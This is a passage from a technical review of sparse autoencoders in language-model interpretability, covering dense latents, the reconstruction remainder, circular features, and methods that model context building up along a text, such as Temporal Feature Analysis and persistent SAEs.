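The sixth kind is a pair of latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The pair has no obvious meaning, and it appeared in layer 12 regardless of the SAE's L0 and size.

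The share of dense latents is roughly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues also measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers. Layers 0 to 4 have similar subspaces, as do layers 10 to 22, and the last few layers differ from both groups. The dense subspace thus changes with the function of the layers, which would be surprising if dense latents were only a by-product of training.

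### How much depends on the SAE's settings

Dense latents can also result from a badly chosen L0. Gao and colleagues found many of them in SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose layers are only 768 wide, from about k = 256 and especially at k = 512. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on every input. These SAEs' latents seemed noticeably less interpretable, and the usual relation between k and reconstruction error no longer held.

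A low L0 can also distort latents, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments it distorted those for frequent features most. They didn't count dense latents in language models, so their results don't show how many come from a wrong L0. The sparsity rule also matters, since TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more latents active on over 10 per cent of tokens than some other types.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that dense latents can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is. Researchers usually average interpretability scores over randomly chosen latents. Dense latents have little effect on this average because they are rare, making up fewer than 1 in 100 latents in layer 25 of Gemma. But they make up a much larger share of the latents active on each token. With an L0 of 100, the 105 dense latents in that layer would account for more than a tenth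 of the active latents on an average token.

One response is to penalize frequent latents during training, as *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes. A reader objected in a comment on it that such latents may be the basis directions of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. For example, an SAE might replace a latent for the start of a sentence with separate latents for sentence starts in recipes, court rulings and football reports.

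Even for a genuinely dense quantity, the activation frequency of its latents depends on the sparsity setting. Suppose t varies on every token, following a normal distribution around zero, and the SAE pays a penalty of λ per active latent. Activating a latent removes t² from the squared error, so it is worthwhile only if t² is greater than λ. An SAE with one latent for positive and one for negative values then gives these results:

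| Variance of t | Activation frequency of each latent | Share of the variance left out |
|---|---|---|
| 4λ | 31% | 3% |
| λ | 16% | 20% |
| λ/4 | 2% | 74% |

The quantity is present on every token in all three rows, but in the last row neither latent counts as dense and the SAE leaves out most of it. Dense latents can therefore disappear under a stricter setting, and their disappearance does not show that they were artefacts.

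Sun and colleagues varied L0 only for the latents aligned with the first principal component, so their results don't show how many dense latents a better L0 would remove. Their evidence that some dense quantities are real is stronger, because much of it doesn't depend on when a latent is active. They measured position from projections of the activations, and measured the change in entropy by removing a direction from the model.

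### The part that SAEs fail to reconstruct

As the last row of the table shows, a dense quantity can also end up in the remainder, the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction:

e(x) = f(x) − f̂(x).

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the results of SAEs with an L0 of about 60. With m latents, as Shi and colleagues report the fit, the unexplained share of the variance is

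0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317).

This gives a remainder of about 31 per cent for 16,384 latents, 25 per cent for 131,072 and 22 per cent for a million. Larger dictionaries reduce the remainder, but on this curve it never falls below 18.6 per cent. That limit is extrapolated for one L0 and doesn't apply to SAEs with more active latents. Shi and colleagues also cite SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 33.5 million latents. These SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was left unexplained.

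The remainder is partly predictable from the original activation vector. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear function that predicts the remainder's squared length from that vector, and it explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation on new tokens. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Predicting the remainder itself, as a vector, was harder, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72 that was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise this as predicting about half of the remainder. Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average over the vector's components, which have different variances, so it isn't necessarily the share of total variance explained.

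A two-dimensional example shows why part of the remainder is predictable. If a dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) but lacks (0, 1), the remainder for the vector (3, 2) is (0, 2). In general, the remainder is the vector with its first number set to zero, which a linear function can compute. If the SAE instead has both directions but leaves a latent inactive when its reading falls below a threshold, the remainder depends on whether the reading passed the threshold, and a linear function can't reproduce that exactly.

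Engels and colleagues therefore split the remainder into linear error, which a linear function of f(x) can predict, and non-linear error, which is the rest. In middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about as much non-linear error. Raising L0 reduced the non-linear error. Both kinds increased the model's prediction error roughly in proportion to their size.

### Possible sources of the remainder

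Engels and colleagues model the remainder as a sum of three terms: features missing from the dictionary, a dense part of the activations, and errors that the SAE introduces. They suggest that linear error consists mostly of the first two terms and non-linear error mostly of the third. To check this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, left out some latents and added noise in place of the other two terms. Their estimates followed the amount of noise closely (correlations of 0.98 and 0.90). The method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on the structure of the data. Shi and colleagues add that if a linear function can predict some of the SAE's own errors, the estimate of the dense part will be too high.

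Missing rare features would explain why linear error falls as the dictionary grows. If so, the recovery principle implies that training an SAE on texts where the missing concepts are common should also reduce this error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested this with clinical text and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller and less linearly predictable remainders than the general Gemma Scope SAEs, so the general SAEs had missed structure that a dictionary could represent.

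*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that an SAE with an L1 penalty can leave a pattern in its remainder if reconstructing the pattern would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, violated this condition on computer code, so reconstructing some of the patterns left in the remainder would have lowered their training loss.

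Dense structure could explain the limit that reconstruction error approaches as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their reconstruction errors, and suggested that activations contain a component without sparse structure. To test the idea, they trained SAEs on Gaussian vectors. According to the exponents Shi and colleagues report, a tenfold larger dictionary reduces the size-dependent part of the error by about 45 per cent for GPT-2 small but only 9 per cent for Gaussian vectors. The error from a noise-like component would therefore barely shrink as dictionaries grow. This result doesn't show that language models have such a component.

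Non-linear structure in the model may also explain some of what SAEs leave out. A dictionary of single directions needs many latents to approximate a curve closely, so an SAE with a low L0 may miss part of it. But as Shi and colleagues note, curvature alone doesn't imply that some error would remain however large the dictionary. An SAE's thresholds can also produce non-linear error even when every feature is a direction. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on each kind of error, 59 per cent of the variance in the non-linear error was left unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error. The latents trained on non-linear error were also slightly less interpretable. The non-linear error thus seems to contain fewer missing features, but the difference is small.

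Encoder error is easier to test, because one can keep the dictionary and replace only the encoder. Engels and colleagues did this on Gemma with gradient pursuit, which selects latents step by step for each activation vector, allowing up to as many active latents as the original SAE used. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the non-linear error almost unchanged. On synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that SAE encoders estimated latent values imperfectly even when the dictionary was largely correct. Its own sparse-coding method, ConSDL, recovered both the directions and the values almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Replacing the encoder after training can't repair a wrong dictionary, so better inference during training might still produce a larger gain on Gemma.

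Missing features are the best supported of these explanations for the linear error. The source of the stable non-linear error is less clear. A poor encoder seems to explain little of it, and because it depends on L0, we can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

### Modelling the dense part separately

If activations contain both sparse and dense structure, an obvious approach is to give each its own term:

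f(x) ≈ Dh(x) + Uy(x) + b.

The terms Dh(x) and b are those of an ordinary SAE. U has a small number r of columns, and all r numbers in y(x) can be non-zero on every input. The dense part of the activation would no longer count toward L0. However, the columns of U have no individual meaning, because without sparsity a rotated set would work equally well. An analyst would learn a dense subspace and still have to find out what the model stores in it.

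Engels and colleagues suggest adding such a low-rank channel to SAEs but don't test it. They also point to older work outside language models, such as robust principal component analysis, which splits a table of data into a low-rank part and a part with few non-zero entries, and a dictionary-learning method that Tasissa and colleagues developed for mixed dense and sparse signals. In their retraining test, Sun and colleagues came close to the proposed design by removing a dense subspace and training an SAE on the rest. Almost no new dense latents appeared, which suggests that a low-rank term could hold most of what dense latents represent. It would not capture a noise-like component spread over all the layer's dimensions.

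According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split activations differently. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction that represents how changes in the activations affect the chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. They then approximated a concept's vector with a sum of 16 of these directions, with non-negative weights, and treated the rest as a remainder. This sparse sum typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

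They tested the two parts on a task in which the model generated an item from a category. When they replaced one concept's sparse part with another's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the remainders instead, it appeared there in only 5 per cent. A large remainder can therefore matter little for a particular behaviour. But some of the difference is due to the method, which builds the sparse part from directions chosen for their effect on the output. The experiments used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

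### Analysis without dense latents or the remainder

Filtering out dense latents before studying a model removes information about a token's position in its text, the subject of a passage and the model's certainty. If a change to a prompt makes the model less sure of its answer without changing the answer, the cause could be a nullspace latent, a dense latent that has little direct effect on any particular token. A search limited to rare latents would miss it. Context-binding latents look meaningless when researchers describe them in the usual way, from examples taken from many texts, because the resulting descriptions are vague.

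Ignoring the remainder is riskier still when researchers trace how a model produces an output. They usually build a graph of how latents influence one another and the output, with extra nodes for the remainder. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing the extra nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the behaviour they wanted to explain. In an 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), 39 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through such nodes. This figure can't be compared with the unexplained share of variance, because it measures influence. A graph that includes the extra nodes can match the model's output exactly and still leave much of the computation unexplained.

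When no latent matches a concept, researchers can check whether the model still represents it by training a linear readout on the full activation vector, which includes information the SAE leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) compared latents with such readouts in a model trained on chess games. On a test of how well single latents identify properties of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 and linear readouts scored 0.98. On a second test, which combined several latents to reconstruct the board, the SAEs scored 0.85 and the linear readouts again scored 0.98.

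## Continuous quantities and context that builds up along a text

A short list of features works well for properties that a text either has or lacks. It works less well for a quantity such as the time of year, which varies smoothly and can take several directions to represent. The number of active features may also grow as a text goes on, because a model carries information forward from token to token.

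### Features that take more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. In an idealized version, the activation vector for a day at angle t contains

r cos(t)a₁ + r sin(t)a₂,

where r is the circle's radius and a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This is still a weighted sum of directions, but neither weight means much alone. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at 51 and Sunday at −51, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same weight along a₁. Rotating both directions would also give an equally good description.

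Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller features that are either independent or never active together. The plane where tennis texts lie along one line and cooking texts along another is reducible, because the two topics never occur together. The circle of weekdays is irreducible, because a day's weight on one axis almost determines its weight on the other.

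A circle in a model's activations may only reflect which words occur together. Prieto and colleagues found the circle of months in word counts before they trained any network. They also trained small ReLU networks on 12 synthetic features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle, but with 6 to 10 they used antipodal pairs instead. To test whether models use their circles, Engels, Michaud and colleagues intervened on them in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. They found evidence that the models compute with the circles.

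*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

### Many latents for one curve

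The number of latents an SAE needs to represent a circle depends on how many may be active at once. If two may be active, three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, since each point lies between two of them. If only one may be active, a point at an angle θ from that latent's direction has a squared error of sin²θ. Keeping this error below 1 per cent everywhere requires a latent within 5.7 degrees of each point, or 32 latents in total.

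Each of the 32 latents is active on an arc of about 11 degrees. Its value barely changes within that arc (from 0.995 to 1), so almost all the information about the angle lies in which latent is active. The description is as sparse as possible, but no single latent measures the quantity. Someone who examines the latents one by one will find 32 separate concepts, although the model represents the quantity as one circle. The same precision on a two-dimensional surface would take about 32 × 32 latents.

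The order of the points is still visible in the dictionary, where neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and opposite ones −1. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found their circles by using such similarities to group SAE latents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues likewise found families of latents in which each latent is active for a certain range of character counts. They compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

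Researchers sometimes want local latents. The SpaDE latents of Hindupur and colleagues are local in this sense. In an image model and a small language model, they covered the region of each concept well and matched individual concepts more closely than the latents of other SAEs. A local latent works well for detecting mentions of Tuesday, but explaining how a model gets from Monday to Wednesday requires the circle of days.

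### How activations change along a text

*Priors in Time* examines what happens to activations as context accumulates, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of its measures is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies. To estimate it at, say, token 200, the researchers took the activation vector at that position from many different texts and scaled each to length 1. They then calculated

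intrinsic dimension = 1 / (average of ⟨x, x′⟩² over all pairs of texts).

Suppose the vectors lie along 10 perpendicular directions, each equally common. Two texts then share a direction one time in ten. Their squared inner product is 1 if they share a direction and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.1 and the intrinsic dimension is 10.

In both models, intrinsic dimension rose steadily with token position. As a control, the researchers randomly reordered the activation vectors within each text, so that position 200 might hold the vector from position 3. This makes the data stationary, with the same statistics at every position. The intrinsic dimension of the reordered data was nearly constant, so the growth in the real data depends on the tokens' positions in the text. The similarity between vectors 5 to 20 tokens apart also changed with position.

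The researchers then projected each activation vector onto the space spanned by the vectors of the tokens before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this projection captured up to 80 per cent of the variance. The projection can fit up to 500 weights separately to each vector, which is much easier than predicting the vector in advance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of a random vector's variance. Vectors from an unrelated text would probably capture more, because activations vary more in some directions than in others.

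Individual latents provide further evidence of lasting context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long activation vectors stay aligned with a latent's direction after the latent has been active. They used ordinary SAEs and compared real documents with a control made of sentences from different documents, which keeps the grammar but has no continuing subject. The alignment declined roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 for real documents and about 0.9 for the control. On these curves, real documents retain about 14 per cent of their one-token alignment after 512 tokens, while the control retains less than half a per cent.

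### Whether intrinsic dimension counts concepts

*Priors in Time* uses intrinsic dimension to approximate the number of concepts needed to explain an activation. But the estimate compares many texts at one position, so it measures how varied the texts are. A set of texts can vary widely even if each one expresses a single concept.

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 features with perpendicular directions. Each text activates k of them at random, all with the same value. The formula then gives these results:

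| Active features per text (k) | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 925 |
| 100 | about 92 |

Here the intrinsic dimension falls as k rises, because texts with more active features share more of them. The estimate would be 1,000 in every row if the features' values had random signs, so it does not measure k in either case.

The growth along a text could therefore have a simpler cause. Many texts are still similar after three tokens, but after 300 they cover different subjects. Activations at token 300 would then vary in more directions across texts, even if every token had the same number of active features.

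A component that all activation vectors share can also affect the estimate, because the formula doesn't subtract the average vector. If half of the squared length lies along one common direction and the rest is evenly divided among 100 others, the intrinsic dimension is about 4. If the common direction's share drops to 40 per cent, the intrinsic dimension rises to about 6, although the vectors still use the same 101 directions. The reordering control can't rule out either explanation, since it removes every difference between early and late positions at once.

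It is still plausible that later tokens have more active features, since more context precedes them, but the measured growth is weak evidence for this.

### The assumption in a sum over tokens

An SAE's training loss contains one term for each token. If f_t is the activation vector at position t, h_t the list of latent values and R the sparsity penalty, the loss for a text of T tokens is the sum over t of

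‖f_t − Dh_t‖² + λR(h_t).

*Priors in Time* shows which assumption about text this sum implies. Minimizing a loss L is the same as maximizing e^(−L), which turns the sum into a product. In Bayesian terms, the factors from the reconstruction errors are a likelihood, and those from the penalties are a prior on the latent values:

P(h₁, …, h_T) ∝ e^(−λR(h₁)) × e^(−λR(h₂)) × … × e^(−λR(h_T)).

The prior has a separate factor for each position, all of the same form, so it treats the latent values at different positions as independent and identically distributed. The number of active latents at position t depends only on h_t, so its assumed distribution is the same at token 5 as at token 500. The paper derives the same result for TopK and BatchTopK by treating their limit on active latents as a penalty.

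This assumption is only a prior, so an SAE's latents can depart from it. Under every rule except TopK, an SAE can use more latents on later tokens if they reduce the error enough. Latents can also stay active across a passage despite the assumed independence, because the model's attention layers have already gathered context into each activation vector. An SAE can therefore detect the subject of a passage at every token without looking at earlier tokens.

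### Nearby points with different latents

*Priors in Time* assumes that activation vectors lie on a smooth surface, which may be curved and have any number of dimensions. The paper states that if an SAE reconstructs these vectors well using exactly k latents, and k is no larger than the surface's dimension m near some point, then some vectors close to each other must have different sets of active latents. It calls this change in the active set support switching.

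The proof is by contradiction. If all the points in a neighbourhood activated the same k latents, their reconstructions would lie in a flat region with at most k dimensions. When k is smaller than m, the real points spread out in more than k dimensions, so some of them would be reconstructed badly, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof covers only the case where k is smaller than m. When they are equal, the result depends on curvature. A straight line and a circle both have dimension 1. One latent can describe the whole line, but on the circle the error of a single latent grows as one moves along it, so the SAE eventually has to switch to another. With 32 latents, it switches every 11 degrees. Keeping the squared error to 0.01 per cent would require about 315 latents and a switch roughly once per degree.

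Two points on either side of a support switch can have almost the same activation vector but no active latents in common, so they look unrelated when compared by their SAE latents. The paper suggests that feature splitting is a symptom of this. How often support switching happens in language models depends on the local dimension m, and the intrinsic dimension estimated across texts doesn't measure m.

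### Temporal Feature Analysis

The alternative proposed in *Priors in Time* is Temporal Feature Analysis, which separates what the context already contains from what a token adds. It describes an activation vector as

f_t ≈ Dp_t + Dn_t,

where p_t is the predictable code and n_t the novel code. It computes them as follows:

- An encoder turns the current activation vector and all earlier ones into lists of latent values.
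- An attention layer compares the current list with the earlier lists and forms a weighted average of the earlier ones. This average is p_t, and it can have any number of non-zero entries.
- The method subtracts Dp_t from the activation vector.
- An ordinary SAE encoder with TopK or BatchTopK describes what is left with a few latents. Their values form n_t.

Training minimizes the error of the combined reconstruction, and the sparsity rule applies only to n_t. The method assumes that new information is sparse and has the same distribution at every position, while the total information may grow along the text. Its name for p_t is slightly too strong, because the current activation vector helps choose which earlier tokens the attention layer uses.

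The researchers trained the method on a billion tokens from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how much of the variance it explained.

| Reconstruction | Stories | Web text | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK SAE | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, both parts | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| Predictable part alone | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Novel part alone | 64% | 66% | 65% |

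The predictable part accounted for about 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction's length but little of its variance, because a large component that hardly changes adds length to every vector without making the vectors differ. The sparse part accounted for most of the variance. Overall, the method explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

The predictable code usually had far more non-zero entries than an SAE's code. In one analysis, it used about 2,000 latents, but their values varied in only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. A code can therefore be dense as measured by L0 and still be simple, if its entries rise and fall together.

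### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

The predictable code did best on tests of structure that spans many tokens. For one test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and mark where each event began. Tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. With ordinary SAEs and the novel code, most pairs of tokens had low similarity, and the codes grouped tokens mainly by word.

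Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", and measured how similar the average codes of the subject, verb and object were. These similarities differed strongly between the two versions for SAEs and the novel code, but hardly at all for the predictable code. When the researchers grouped words by their predictable codes, the groups also matched the correct reading in their examples.

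For dialogue, they took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and drew two-dimensional maps of the codes. Only the map of the predictable code both clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's and placed tokens in order. The path of a conversation was also much straighter on this map, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. They had trained all the methods on the base version of Gemma, but these activations came from a chat version.

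The predictable code changes slowly in these results, partly because of how the method computes it. An average over earlier tokens will be similar for neighbouring tokens in almost any text. This could explain the similarity within events, the straight paths and perhaps the stable results for garden-path sentences. A useful comparison would be an ordinary SAE with latent values averaged over recent tokens.

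An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers assigned nine words to the points of a 3-by-3 grid and gave the model a list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring points. After enough words, the model predicted neighbours correctly, and its activations formed a map of the grid. The predictable code reproduced this map much better than the SAEs did. When the researchers used the predictable code to replace a word's position on the map with a different position, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine points. Interventions with SAE codes had essentially no such effect.

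The method worked less well on a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next token, so ordinary SAEs may suit those layers.

### Other ways to include context

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the code sparse and changes the training loss. It reserves 20 per cent of the latents for high-level information, such as the subject of a passage, and leaves the rest for details of individual tokens. An extra loss term pushes the high-level latents towards similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, these latents could minimise this term by never changing.

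With 20 active latents per token, these SAEs were much better than ordinary ones at identifying the subject of an exam question, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. So a sparse code can represent at least some lasting context. When Luo and colleagues trained such SAEs themselves, the division was less clear. The high-level latents changed more smoothly than the others on Gemma-2-2B, as intended, but less smoothly on Pythia-160M.

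Luo and colleagues instead let each latent learn how long to remember. If a_t is a latent's new activation at token t, its running value is

h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and training sets it separately for each latent. (This λ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty.) The SAE reconstructs the activation vector from the running values, but the sparsity rule limits only the new activations. Most latents learned a low λ. The 1 per cent with the highest λ tended to follow broad subjects, and they predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as latents that the researchers had selected with the help of subject labels.

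These slow latents also retained signs of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained classifiers at the end of the suspicious passage and tested them up to 350 tokens later. The performance of classifiers based on ordinary SAEs fell towards chance, while those based on slow latents kept more of the signal. Memory alone may not explain this, because their examples of slow latents in Pythia have λ between about 0.37 and 0.70, and even at 0.70 an activation fades to 3 per cent after ten tokens. Such latents can stay active on a subject for hundreds of tokens only if the model's activations keep reactivating them. Luo and colleagues suggest that both memory and reactivation contribute.

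They also criticize Temporal Feature Analysis for its size. With 16,384 latents, its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, while their own method adds one per latent. They report that Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations less accurately than their SAEs with the same budget. *Priors in Time* had found it about as accurate as ordinary SAEs, but used twice as many training tokens.

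### New concepts per token

Even if the number of active features grows along a text, each token might add only a few. The two numbers are related by a simple formula for a text that has settled into a steady state:

average number of active concepts = new concepts per token × average number of tokens that each stays active.

If each token adds three concepts and each lasts for 50 tokens, about 150 are active at once. The number rises at the start of a text and levels off once old concepts drop out as fast as new ones arrive. A model could therefore receive only a few new concepts at each token and still have a k far above that number.

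The SAEs of Luo and colleagues had about 22 new activations per token and 400 to 500 non-zero running values. By the formula, a running value stayed above zero for at least 20 tokens on average. But many of these may be small remnants. When Luo and colleagues limited the reconstruction to 20 running values per token, its quality stayed within the range of ordinary SAEs. As with word vectors, the count depends on whether small values are included.

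Ordinary SAEs also seem to miss little of the context that their own latents could supply. Luo and colleagues added the previous token's latent values to an SAE's reconstruction, with one adjustable weight per latent. This removed 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of the remaining error on Pythia and about 0.4 per cent on Gemma. Values from unrelated text removed none, so the small gain does depend on the text's own context. The test can't detect context that depends on combinations of latents or on a direction missing from the dictionary.

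These results are therefore consistent with new information being sparse, but they don't establish it, because the researchers chose the number of new latents in advance. One could test more directly whether the number of active features grows along a text by training a TopK SAE equally on all positions and comparing its relative error at early and late tokens. If the number grows, a fixed number of latents should reconstruct later tokens less well, and the error should stop rising once old concepts drop out as fast as new ones arrive. Repeating the comparison at several values of k would help separate this effect from differences in how well the dictionary covers early and late tokens.
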